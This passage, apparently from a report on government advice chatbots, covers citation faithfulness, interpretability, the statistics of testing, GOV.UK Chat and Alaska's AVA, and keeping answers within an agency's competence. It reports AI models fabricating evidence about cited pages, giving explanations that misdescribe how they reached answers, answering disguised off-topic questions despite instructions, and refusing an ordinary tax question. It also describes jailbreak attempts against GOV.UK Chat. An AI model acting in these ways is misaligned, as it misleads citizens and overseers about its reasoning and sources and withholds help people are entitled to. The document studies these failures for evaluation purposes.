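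Khan and Bhuyan admit that the model may only have been following instructions, since it was told to answer from the passages and the pasted words do appear in the altered one. Neither experiment used a frontier model from 2026, and the gap between 57 percent and 3 percent is a reason not to assume any particular rate for an agency's chatbot. The difference between citing a source and using it still matters in practice. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service's account of the British government's chatbot, credits changes to the system prompt and data format with making the model cite the GOV.UK content it uses. Such changes can make a model cite real pages and stop it inventing links, but finding out whether it used those pages takes an experiment.

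The most direct way to test whether a passage influenced an answer is to remove it and run the question again. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) does this for each of ten passages, which takes 11 runs per answer including the original. In its worked example, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered that two film directors had the same nationality. The answer's citations passed the usual check, yet removing one of the cited passages had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output noticeably. The count of seven is less meaningful than it seems, because the method counts changes in wording as well as in substance and sets its threshold so that about half of the passages count as influential in every case.

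Removing a passage can also fail to show that it mattered. If two pages give the 200-euro limit, the answer may stay the same if you remove only one of them. Removing a passage can also make an answer less probable without changing what the model writes.

### What happened inside the model

Whoever runs the model can inspect its parameters and every intermediate result of the computation, but these are billions of numbers that are hard to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, in which researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal steps. Many of the second network's units, called features, respond to something recognisable, such as a famous name. The researchers trace which features strengthen or weaken each other on a given question, then test the result by switching the corresponding activity on or off in the original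 model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had a default tendency to decline to answer, which features for familiar people and things suppressed. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but said it did not know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin played chess.

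This suggests that some hallucinations arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. A model may well recognise the term "housing allowance" in the same way without having learned the reporting deadline.

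The method would be hard to use in a dispute about one answer. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The readable network is an imperfect copy of the model, and analyzing a short prompt can take hours of expert work. An agency that rents a model through the internet could not use the method, because it has no access to the model's internal states.

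Asking the model for an explanation takes much less work, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match how the model reached its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Wallat and colleagues cite earlier findings that the influence of this text varies widely between tasks, from strongly affecting the answer to hardly affecting it at all.

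Explanations can also contain invented evidence. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 could tell if the cited page of a court decision supported a legal claim, with some page numbers replaced by wrong ones. GPT-5 accepted one wrong page, which was about competition between casinos, and said it contained a sentence about judging statements in context. In about two-thirds of the explanations it gave for accepting a wrong page, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there.

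Citations also have an internal mechanism. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model for the capital of Uganda twice, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one place at a time, and checked whether the model still favored opening a citation bracket after its answer. The result depended heavily on whether "Uganda" appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal state at the point where it writes the answer was not among the strongest influences.

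The researchers also amplified the components involved in citing by a factor of 1.2. The model then added more than 90 percent of the citations it had been leaving out, and its answers stayed about as accurate. So in this small model, a citation after a correct answer is weak evidence that the answer came from the document. Larger models may work differently.

### Why the same question can get another answer

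If a citizen complains about an answer, asking the chatbot the same question again may produce a different one, even with sampling switched off. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on how many other people's questions the server is processing at that moment. This usually has no visible effect, but if "Yes" and "No" are almost equally probable as the first word, a tiny difference in the total can change which one the chatbot gives.

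The input may also have changed since the citizen asked, because the agency may have updated a page, adjusted the system prompt or rebuilt its search index. The provider may have updated the model. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of medical references, the researchers could not control the sampling or the hidden system prompts because they used commercial web interfaces. An agency that connects to a model through a programming interface has more control over these conditions, but not over how the provider's servers group the questions.

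### What a log can prove

Suppose the student follows the chatbot's advice and does not report the weekend job, and the agency later demands money back. The agency has logged the system prompt, the whole conversation, the retrieved passages, the model version and settings, and the answer.

An unaltered log shows what the student typed and what the chatbot replied. This is enough to establish that the advice was wrong for this student and that the search missed the page with the exception. Reading many such logs also helps an agency find recurring faults, and the Government Digital Service has had experts do this for GOV.UK Chat.

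The same kind of record can partly explain the 14-day deadline. If no passage, instruction or earlier message contains a deadline, the model must have added it. But if one of the passages mentions 14 days, perhaps for another benefit, the record cannot prove that the model took the deadline from there, because it might have written the same thing without that passage.

An official could run the logged input again, say 100 times. If 30 of the answers to the student are "No", the chatbot was prone to this error. The official could then add the missing page and run another 100. If only 2 of those are wrong, its absence very probably contributed to the error rate. Such runs measure what the system tends to do, but they can't establish why it gave the logged answer. Even 100 correct answers would not prove that the logged one was correct or that the log is false. The runs also require the original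 model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

The student may not trust a log that the agency keeps about itself. The student may have saved a copy of the messages, but presumably not of the passages or the system prompt. To protect those parts of the log, the agency could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry with an outside body, which would make any later change to the entry detectable.

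Using the log, an answer can be traced only to the people who chose the documents, wrote the system prompt and selected the model. The log doesn't identify an official who approved the text, as the records for a pre-written answer do.

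## Why can testing before launch not establish that the answers will be correct?

Before launch, an agency can put questions to the chatbot, mark the answers and fix the faults. This catches many errors before they reach citizens. But people can ask an unlimited number of different questions, so any test covers only a sample. No program can reliably mark free text, so people have to spend time marking the answers. Citizens also ask different questions from testers, and the model, the prompt and the source pages keep changing after the test.

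### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the housing allowance agency draws its test questions at random from the questions citizens really ask, and a share p of the answers to such questions is wrong. The chance that n independent tests turn up no wrong answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n answers were right, the agency can work out how high p could be before such a result would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw that line at 5 percent:

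```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. After 1,000 tests without an error, the upper limit on p is about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 wrong answers per million. The chatbot may be far better than that, but one with exactly that error rate would still pass all 1,000 tests one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is wrong, the agency needs about 30,000 tests without an error, or about 47,000 if one answer is wrong. This limit does not depend on the lower bounds on hallucination, and it would apply even to a chatbot that never made a mistake.

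Chatbots make mistakes in tests, so the result is usually a percentage of correct answers with a margin of error. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 1.9 percentage points, and the true share probably lies between 88 and 92 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent. If the 1,000 questions cover 100 topics in ten wordings each, and the chatbot gets all ten wordings of a topic right or all ten wrong, the agency has effectively run only 100 tests. Even if it finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 3 percent.

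*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, applied the same binomial reasoning to aircraft and nuclear control in 1993. If a system may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, even with 10,000 copies running at once. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

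Advice on benefits does not have to be that reliable, and a chatbot can answer thousands of test questions overnight. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could establish very high reliability for a system that receives few inputs in use and runs quickly in tests. They added that someone must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. For a chatbot, this checking takes most of the time. If an official needs three minutes per answer, marking 30,000 answers takes 1,500 hours, close to a full working year.

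Fixing faults as testing finds them does not remove the need to check a very large number of answers. Testing finds the common faults first, and each later one takes longer to find. A fault that affects one question in 10,000 will turn up on average once in 10,000 marked answers. In an older experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, programmers repaired a program one bug at a time. By the third repair, its failure rate per input had fallen to 0.26 percent, but the next three repairs only brought it down to 0.08 percent.

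### Forecasting failures that the test did not show

An agency may worry most about one rare and serious error, such as telling a citizen that an appeal has no deadline. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller test. The method measures how probable the error is for each test question, because a question with a 1 percent chance of producing it can look harmless in a single trial. It then extrapolates from the riskiest questions in the test to the riskier ones that a larger number of users would ask.

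Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the riskiest 1 percent each have at least a 1 percent chance of producing the error, and the riskiest 0.1 percent have at least a 10 percent chance. The method assumes that −ln of this probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Here it halves, from 4.6 to 2.3. Two more halvings give 1.15 and 0.58, or probabilities of 32 percent for 10,000 questions and 56 percent for 100,000. Among 100,000 questions, the agency should expect about one that is more likely than not to produce the error, even though no question in the test was that risky. In practice the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

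They tested this method mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, the method underestimated the highest risk about a third of the time.

A factor of ten is useful when there is no other estimate, but the method needs a quick way to recognise bad output. Jones and colleagues could look for a set sentence or a keyword, such as "bleach" in an answer about chlorine gas, but no keyword identifies a wrong answer about housing allowance. In their most realistic experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each question. An agency that did this with 1,000 questions would have at least 100,000 answers to mark. The method needs fewer questions but more answers to each, so it may not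 save any labour for public advice. The researchers also assumed that the test questions come from the same population as the real ones.

### Marking free text

A program can test a tax calculator by comparing its output with the correct number. But a language model's correct answer to the student with the weekend job could be worded in thousands of ways, and a wrong answer could differ from a correct one by a single clause.

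Some researchers use a language model as the marker. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, one model wrote the 22,066 questions and expected answers from 2,781 gov.uk pages, and a second, quite small model marks the tested answers claim by claim. A claim counts as supported only if the expected answer backs it up. If the expected answer contains K facts, and the tested answer makes K̂ claims of which S are supported, the score is:

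```
precision = S / K̂
recall    = min(S / K, 1)
F1@K      = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose the expected answer to the student has ten facts, including the exception for people with a student grant. A chatbot that states the other nine correctly but leaves out the exception has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.9, for a score of 0.95. Leaving out the telephone number instead would give the same score. And since S counts supported claims rather than distinct facts, an answer that states the nine facts and repeats one in different words could score 1 without the exception.

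The benchmark's researchers compared a sample of 100 outputs with human judgement and found only minor differences over which claims were supported. But this agreement is about whether outputs match the expected answers, which the scoring treats as perfect. Three people checked 100 of the 22,066 pairs for quality.

Such scores still show a model's general habits. GPT-5.2 had a median of 0.96 and a mean of 0.81 on a sample of 500 questions, so its typical answer matched the expected one closely, but a minority matched it very poorly. All 11 models seldom declined to answer, doing so at most 1.4 percent of the time when they had no example answers to imitate. An agency can use such results to choose between models, but it will probably want a person to read answers about people's rights before approving them.

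Alaska's courts have a chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), that explains probate, the procedure for passing on a dead person's property. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), the team planned to spend three months on the project but took well over fifteen. Early versions sometimes went beyond the court's own material. For example, when asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, but the state has no law school.

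The team wrote 91 test questions. Staff put each one to AVA, recorded the answer and judged its accuracy and clarity. The supplier, LawDroid, then adjusted the system. The process took too long to repeat after each round of changes, so the team cut the list to 16 questions, or 15 by the count in Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). The limit was staff time rather than the cost of running the chatbot. LawDroid's founder told NBC News that 20 questions cost about 11 cents in one configuration, so all 91 would have cost around 50 cents.

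If the team had drawn its questions at random, the formula above would put the upper limit on the error rate at 3.2 percent for 91 error-free answers and 17 percent for 16. But it kept some questions that AVA had got wrong, some difficult ones and some that it expected people to ask often, so neither limit strictly applies. Such a test is a sensible way to check that an old fault has not returned, but it can't be used to estimate how often AVA will be wrong.

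The Alaska Court System launched the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) in January 2026 with a more modest goal than it had first set. It had wanted AVA to do what the staff on its self-help line do, but its administrative director, Stacey Marz, said the courts were not confident that it could, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* tells users to check every answer against the linked pages.

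### Questions that testers do not ask

Even with unlimited time for marking, an agency would have to choose which questions to test. An official who tests the housing allowance chatbot knows that student grants matter and is likely to write, "I get housing allowance and a student grant, and I have started working." The chatbot may well answer this correctly, but the student who left out the grant asked a harder question. Researchers call a difference between the test questions and the real ones distribution shift.

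Suppose the chatbot is right 98 percent of the time when a question contains all the relevant facts and 50 percent of the time when one is missing. If officials write only complete test questions, it will score about 98 percent. If a fifth of citizens leave something out, it will be right about 88 percent of the time for citizens (0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 50). Testing more questions of the same kind would only make the agency more certain of the 98 percent figure, which would still be too high for citizens' questions.

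Test questions written by language models have a similar weakness. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* explains that they tend to be grammatically stiff and full of keywords, while people write colloquially, at length and ambiguously. The paper therefore had its model imitate the style of real posts from forums such as Reddit. This helps with the wording, but a model that writes a question from a page about a benefit starts from the answer, whereas many citizens do not know which benefit or rule applies to their problem.

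A trial with real users is the best remedy, since they supply their own questions, but these can still differ from the questions asked after launch. Volunteers may be more at ease with technology than later users, and people may start asking harder questions once the easy ones go well. A change in the law can bring thousands of questions that nobody asked during the trial.

### GOV.UK Chat

The British government ran unusually large trials of this kind with GOV.UK Chat, which uses the guidance on the government's website to answer questions. Its developers have published a good deal about how they built and tested it.

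*DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the Government Digital Service's official record, describes how the version tested in late 2025 handled a question. Software first rejected questions that contained a telephone number, e-mail address or card number. A language model then sorted the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or something the guidance could answer. For the last type, a search program compared the question's meaning with that of roughly 700,000 passages from about 100,000 pages. The Government Digital Service later explained that the search also gave extra weight to document types that are more likely to be current and relevant. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an answer from the passages found. A language model then checked the answer for personal advice, tone and quality, and the user saw it only if it passed.

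The team judged each new version by six criteria:

- Groundedness: the answer strictly follows the GOV.UK passages that the search found.
- Relevance and answer rate: the answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles questions outside its scope properly.
- Factual accuracy: every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
- Factual completeness: the answer includes all necessary details.
- Reliability: performance and answers are consistent.
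- Reputational safety: the chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content.

To compare versions of GOV.UK Chat quickly, the Government Digital Service used a language model to mark answers to stored questions against ideal answers. Experts from government departments also scored answers by hand. The Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 percent at the earliest benchmark to 90 percent. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published content, and many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with only part of the question.

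The 90 percent figure is probably precise enough for its purpose. The team reviewed 1,084 answers from the first pilot, on the web, and the answers to 1,338 questions from the second, in an app. It does not say which sample the figure comes from, but the margin of error would be under 2 points for either. It is less clear how much the chatbot improved, because the earlier results may be based on different questions. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to parliament by the science minister, Vallance (2024), gives 80 percent for the prototype tested in November 2023, which is higher than the "earliest" figure of 76 percent.

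Accuracy is measured only on the questions that the chatbot answered. It answered 88 percent of those within its scope, after the team had taught it to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. If both figures hold for the same questions, about 79 percent of in-scope questions got an accurate and complete answer (0.88 × 0.90). A more cautious chatbot could raise its accuracy by declining harder questions, so accuracy should be reported with the share of questions answered.

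Greater accuracy also takes more time. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average, partly because the latest models were more powerful but slower. Users in tests were more satisfied when answers came faster. The team considered showing the first words while the model was still writing the rest, but it would have had to redesign some of the safety checks.

During the two pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful answer, and all of them failed. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate could still be as high as one in 170. That limit assumes that later attempts will resemble the earlier ones, but people who attack a system learn from their failures.

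The chatbot became available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and the government officially launched it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, and it was performing as well as in the recent pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If it answered 13,000 of those questions with 90 percent accuracy, about 1,300 answers contained an error or omission. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) described a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy" and gave no newer accuracy figure.

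In May, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which helps people who cannot afford a tax adviser, asked the GOV.UK chatbot a range of common tax questions. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (June 2026), the group praised the chatbot's answer to a question about £5,000 of bank interest. It gave the right threshold for registering for a tax return, £10,000 of savings income, and mentioned that other circumstances could still require a return.

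Two other answers were worse. When asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot said that no capital gains tax would arise. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. The other question was whether somebody with a pension of £33,000 had to return the heating payment. The chatbot began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." But the question mentioned only a pension, and the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, so someone with another £3,000 of taxable income would have to repay. The chatbot did suggest checking whether one's income was over the threshold, and it linked to the right guidance, but this came further down, where a reader who stopped after the first line would have missed it.

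Like the student with the weekend job, the pensioner left out a fact without knowing it mattered, and got a "No" that is correct for many people who could have typed the same words.

The consumer organisation Which? found more omissions. An answer about rental income gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance but didn't explain that landlords must choose between it and deducting their actual expenses. It also left out new digital reporting rules for landlords and self-employed people who earn more than £50,000. When the tester asked about those rules directly, the chatbot described them in detail, with thresholds and dates. It repeatedly refused to answer a question about reducing inheritance tax. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) repeats a Times report that the tax expert Dan Neidle had received misleading answers on capital gains tax and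 on who qualifies for tax-free childcare.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group thought that accuracy on its questions was below 90 percent, but it gave no figure and stressed that its sample was small. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) summarised the tests in July but added no measurements. The tests do not refute the government's figure of 90 percent, which is an average over all topics. If tax made up a fifth of the questions and the chatbot got 70 percent of them right, 95 percent on everything else would still give 90 percent overall, but the relevant figure for people with a tax question would be 70 percent. To publish accuracy by topic, an agency needs enough marked answers for each topic. With 50 answers per topic, the margin of error around 90 percent is about 8 points.

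Users bear the remaining risk. The Government Digital Service's terms of use, *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), make them responsible for checking the answers. According to Which?, a taxpayer who acts on a wrong answer still owes the tax and possibly a penalty, and blaming the chatbot is unlikely to avoid that penalty because the app repeatedly displays reminders to check.

### A system that changes after the test

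A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. This is a small problem for a chatbot with pre-written answers, because each answer stays the same until someone edits it, and the editor knows which text to check. In a generative chatbot, one change to the system can alter any answer.

Source pages change most often. GOV.UK Chat updates its search index each time somebody publishes or revises a page. Suppose the housing allowance agency adds a page about part-time work. The new page matches many questions about jobs, so it takes one of the few places among the retrieved passages and displaces the page with the exception for students. Answers that were correct in the test are now wrong, even though every page is accurate and nobody has changed the model.

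The tests also go out of date when the law changes. If the reporting limit rises from 200 to 250 euros, a test whose expected answer is "200" will mark the right answer as wrong until someone updates the test. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* acknowledges that its expected answers became outdated almost as soon as it appeared, and describes plans for regular updates.

Models change less often but more thoroughly. GOV.UK Chat first used the technology behind ChatGPT and moved to Anthropic's Claude during development, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. An agency can usually prevent unannounced changes by requesting a specific dated version of a model, as the British team did in its 2025 test, but providers eventually withdraw old versions. LawDroid's founder told NBC News that the Alaskan team expects to have to check AVA regularly and adjust its prompts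 as new models replace old ones.

After each change, the agency can rerun its stored questions. This is worth automating because it quickly shows whether a known fault has come back. But to be as sure of the error rate as it was after the original test, the agency would have to mark a fresh set of answers. If it had marked 30,000 answers to show an error rate below one in 10,000, repeating the work would take another 1,500 hours, even if only one sentence in the system prompt had changed.

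### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification is an alternative to testing for some software. It is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody tried. It also works for neural networks, within limits.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It computes two intermediate values and adds them:

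```
h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y  = h₁ + h₂
```

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. There are infinitely many inputs, so no amount of testing would prove it. A verifier instead works out the range of each value. Since h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1, y is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the property. The verifier then splits the inputs into two cases. If x₂ is at most 0.5, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ at most 0.5. If x₂ is at least 0.5, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ at most 1. In both cases y is at most 1.5, which completes the proof.

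One split was enough here. In a larger network, the rough ranges get looser with each layer, and the number of cases can double with each additional unit that needs splitting. In a well-known early success in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University analyzed experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The researchers proved, for instance, that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

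Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, typically to prove that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture do not change its label. Proofs about transformers, the kind of network inside language models, have mostly covered small classifiers and small changes to the input, such as replacing words in a given sentence with synonyms. A public chatbot may use a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and run it hundreds of times to write one answer.

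Better tools may narrow that gap, but size is the lesser difficulty. A proof needs a precisely stated property. "Never reports clear of conflict" is a condition on a few output numbers. To state "this advice is correct" in the same way, somebody would have to define, for every message that a citizen might type, which of all possible texts are true, complete and applicable. That definition would have to include the law in force and the meaning of ordinary language. (Software that proves a single finished answer against a set of formal rules has an easier task, because it does not have to cover all possible answers in advance.)

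The same "No" would be right for a person who sent the student's message but had no student grant. Verification also could not distinguish these two cases, because the verified property could only relate the chatbot's input to its output, and the grant appears in neither.

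## Why can answers outside an agency's competence not be ruled out?

No agency can prove before launch that every answer its chatbot gives will be correct. Nor can it guarantee that the chatbot will stay within the agency's competence, meaning the matters on which the agency has legal authority to act and advise. Under that narrower guarantee, a tax agency's chatbot might sometimes be wrong about tax but would never advise anyone on immigration. An agency can make answers outside its competence rare, but it cannot rule them out, because the model that explains the tax rules can also write about almost anything else.

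### How an answer exceeds competence

Some answers outside the agency's competence, such as a recipe or a poem, have nothing to do with its work. They are embarrassing, but few people would act on them as official advice.

Answers on matters another authority handles are more dangerous, because they look like any other advice from the agency. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested general-purpose models on questions about government services. One model, Qwen3-32B, told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. It isn't, because Scotland runs its own scheme.

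A chatbot can also go too far within the agency's own subject by turning general advice into a judgement on one person's case. The same model told a small charity to follow the standard tax return deadline without asking for its legal form, which determines what return it must file and when. If a Finnish authority's program makes an official decision, the stricter rules on automated decisions in the Administrative Procedure Act apply instead of section 6a, as Hallitus explains. Advice has to fit the person's situation to be correct, so it can't always stay general. But a chatbot can explain which facts a decision depends on without making the decision.

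Section 8 of the same act requires an authority to give advice within the limits of its competence and, if a matter belongs to another authority, to try to direct the person there. A chatbot that gives the same refusal to every outside question does not do this. To refer people correctly, it has to recognise what they are asking about and which authority handles it, so even a tax agency needs a model that knows about more than tax.

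### A tax question that depends on a work permit

Suppose a country taxes foreign specialists at a flat rate of 25 percent while their work permit is valid. The tax agency applies the rate, and the immigration service decides on permits. A specialist asks the tax agency's chatbot, "My work permit ran out in May, but I've applied for a new one. Do I still pay 25 percent?"

A good answer would be that the rate applies while the permit is in force, and that the immigration service can tell the specialist whether it stays in force during a renewal. But the model could easily write, "Yes. Your old permit stays valid while you wait for a decision, so you still pay 25 percent." The model would then be deciding a point of immigration law for someone whose application the tax agency has never seen. If the specialist applied too late, the permit may have lapsed, and the specialist may go on working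 illegally because of the tax agency's advice.

Real tax law also has such links. In the United States, for instance, a green card generally makes its holder a resident for income tax purposes.

### Instructions in the system prompt

The easiest way to confine a chatbot to tax questions is to tell it in the system prompt to answer only those and refer people elsewhere for the rest. As with any system prompt instruction, the model may not follow it.

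Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well such instructions work. They wrote system prompts for 21 chatbots with narrow jobs, such as helping a bank's customers or scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the chatbot should and should not answer, supplied a standard reply to off-topic questions, and gave examples of good refusals. Every chatbot received 50 questions it should answer and 3,351 off-topic ones from a large collection of exam questions. It also received versions of the off-topic questions that a language model had rewritten to look like part of the chatbot's job while keeping the same answers. For example, a patient might ask the appointment chatbot a chemistry question, saying they want to settle it before booking.

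Three large open models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, answered 12 percent of the plain off-topic questions on average and 83 percent of the disguised ones. Some commercial models did much better:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro answered less than 1 percent of the off-topic questions, disguised or not, but refused 5 percent of the proper ones.
- Claude Opus 4.1 refused almost no proper questions and answered about 5 percent of the off-topic ones, disguised or not.
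- GPT-5 answered 2 percent of the plain off-topic questions and 37 percent of the disguised ones.

With a further disguise, which they did not publish, the researchers got both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a programming question.

Citizens seldom disguise exam questions, so the 83 percent is a poor guide to how often a public chatbot would stray. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But the work permit question resembles the disguised ones, because it is worded as a tax question and part of the answer lies outside tax. Even at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 0.8 percent, a service that received 3,000 such questions a year would give about 24 answers outside the agency's competence.

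A chatbot that has answered one question outside its agency's competence is also more likely to answer the next. As a chatbot for personnel questions, Llama-3.3 70B normally refused 69 percent of the disguised questions, but only 3 percent right after it had answered one. If the tax chatbot has told the specialist that the permit is valid, it may well go on to advise on the family's permits too.

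Refusal rates also depend on the language. Gemma-3 27B refused 94 percent of the plain off-topic questions in English but only 50 percent in Chinese. Lei and colleagues did not test Finnish, so a Finnish agency cannot assume that the English results carry over.

### Limiting the search to the agency's documents

The tax agency can restrict the search program to its own pages, so that the model receives no passages on immigration law with the question. But the model still has everything it learned in training.

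A model also needs much of that general knowledge to work out that "got a saturday job" means a rise in income, and to write a clear sentence about it. The same parameters hold a good deal of immigration law from many countries, and an operator can't cleanly delete one subject and keep the rest. In the specialist's case, the tax page gives the rate "while the permit is in force" but does not cover renewals. The model can fill this gap with a rule it learned elsewhere, perhaps from another country.

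In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, 11 models answered from training alone, with no limit on what they could add. Depending on the model, answers made an average of 5 to 17 more claims than the expected answers, which were based on gov.uk. Claude 4.5 Haiku added the most, at about 17.

Some of this surplus stays within official information. To reach its average score of 0.87 with 27 claims against ten facts, Claude 4.5 Haiku must have made about 21 claims that the expected answer supports, so many of them repeat one another. The other six or so have no support in the expected answer, though they may be true and may even appear elsewhere on gov.uk.

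Making answers shorter did not reliably help. When the researchers showed the models three sample answers to imitate, six models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored slightly lower, by 0.006 to 0.045. The models had evidently cut some supported claims.

A chatbot that receives official passages should add less of its own. The Government Digital Service instructs GOV.UK Chat to use only GOV.UK guidance, and to give a partial answer where the guidance does not fully cover a question. The specialist needs a partial answer, but the instruction cannot guarantee that the model stops after the tax half of the question.

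### Routing questions by type

The tax agency could also use a router like the one in GOV.UK Chat, which sorts questions before the model answers them. The router would let through only questions about tax. It could stop a request for a poem quite reliably.

The router fails on the specialist's question because the question really is about tax. If the router lets it through, the model may rule on the permit. If the router blocks every question that mentions permits, the tax agency refuses to tell taxpayers which rate they pay.

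A more elaborate router could split the question, answer the part about tax and refer the specialist to the immigration service for the rest, but only if the question mentions both. If the specialist only types "Do I still pay 25 percent this year?", there is nothing to split, and immigration law comes in only when the model writes something like "yes, since you are here on a work permit". The agency could also search finished answers for statements about permits, but the search would flag the good answer too, because it contains such a statement.

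Adding more barriers helps less when they tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose the router and the system prompt each fail to stop 10 percent of stray questions. If they failed independently, only 1 percent would get past both. But a mixed question can get past both for the same reason, because it resembles a proper one. If both fail on the same questions, the share that gets through stays near 10 percent.

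### Training the model to decline

Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, and an agency with access to a model's parameters could train it further on its own examples. For the specialist's question, the model would have to learn to answer one part and decline the other.

Language models often answer even when a question plainly lacks a necessary fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions had no definite answer because nobody knows it, the question rests on a false premise, or a detail is missing. In one example, a dog's owner gives the dose of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but does not mention its weight. The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty,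 asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. A small language model classified the responses, and it was right for 88 percent of a sample that people had labelled.

On some datasets the models abstained nearly every time they should have, but on one set of medical questions they almost never did. Larger models were no better. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as often as the version with 8 billion. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the same models without it. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to say that a problem is unsolvable.

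Kirichenko and colleagues also followed an open model, Tülu 3, through the stages of its post-training. It got better at abstaining in most situations but worse when the question left out necessary details. They suspect that the training data contained too few such questions. These are probably the most important kind for public advice, since the student with the weekend job and the charity both left out a fact that mattered. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing many needless refusals, though the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

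Some newer models, such as the two from Google with a hallucination rate of 4 percent, decline far more readily when they lack the answer. This does not ensure that they stay within an agency's competence, which is a legal limit and does not depend on whether the model can answer correctly. A model that could answer every question about immigration law correctly would have no uncertainty to make it decline the specialist's question, but the tax agency would still have no authority to answer it.

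### America.gov

In the autumn of 2026, the US government's new chatbot gave official-looking answers on politics and then refused some of the same questions. President Trump launched it at America.gov on 29 September. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources and only provides information for now, with forms and applications to follow in 2027. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that Joe Gebbia, who led the project, said Google's Gemini and the Grok model from Elon Musk's company had assisted in its development.

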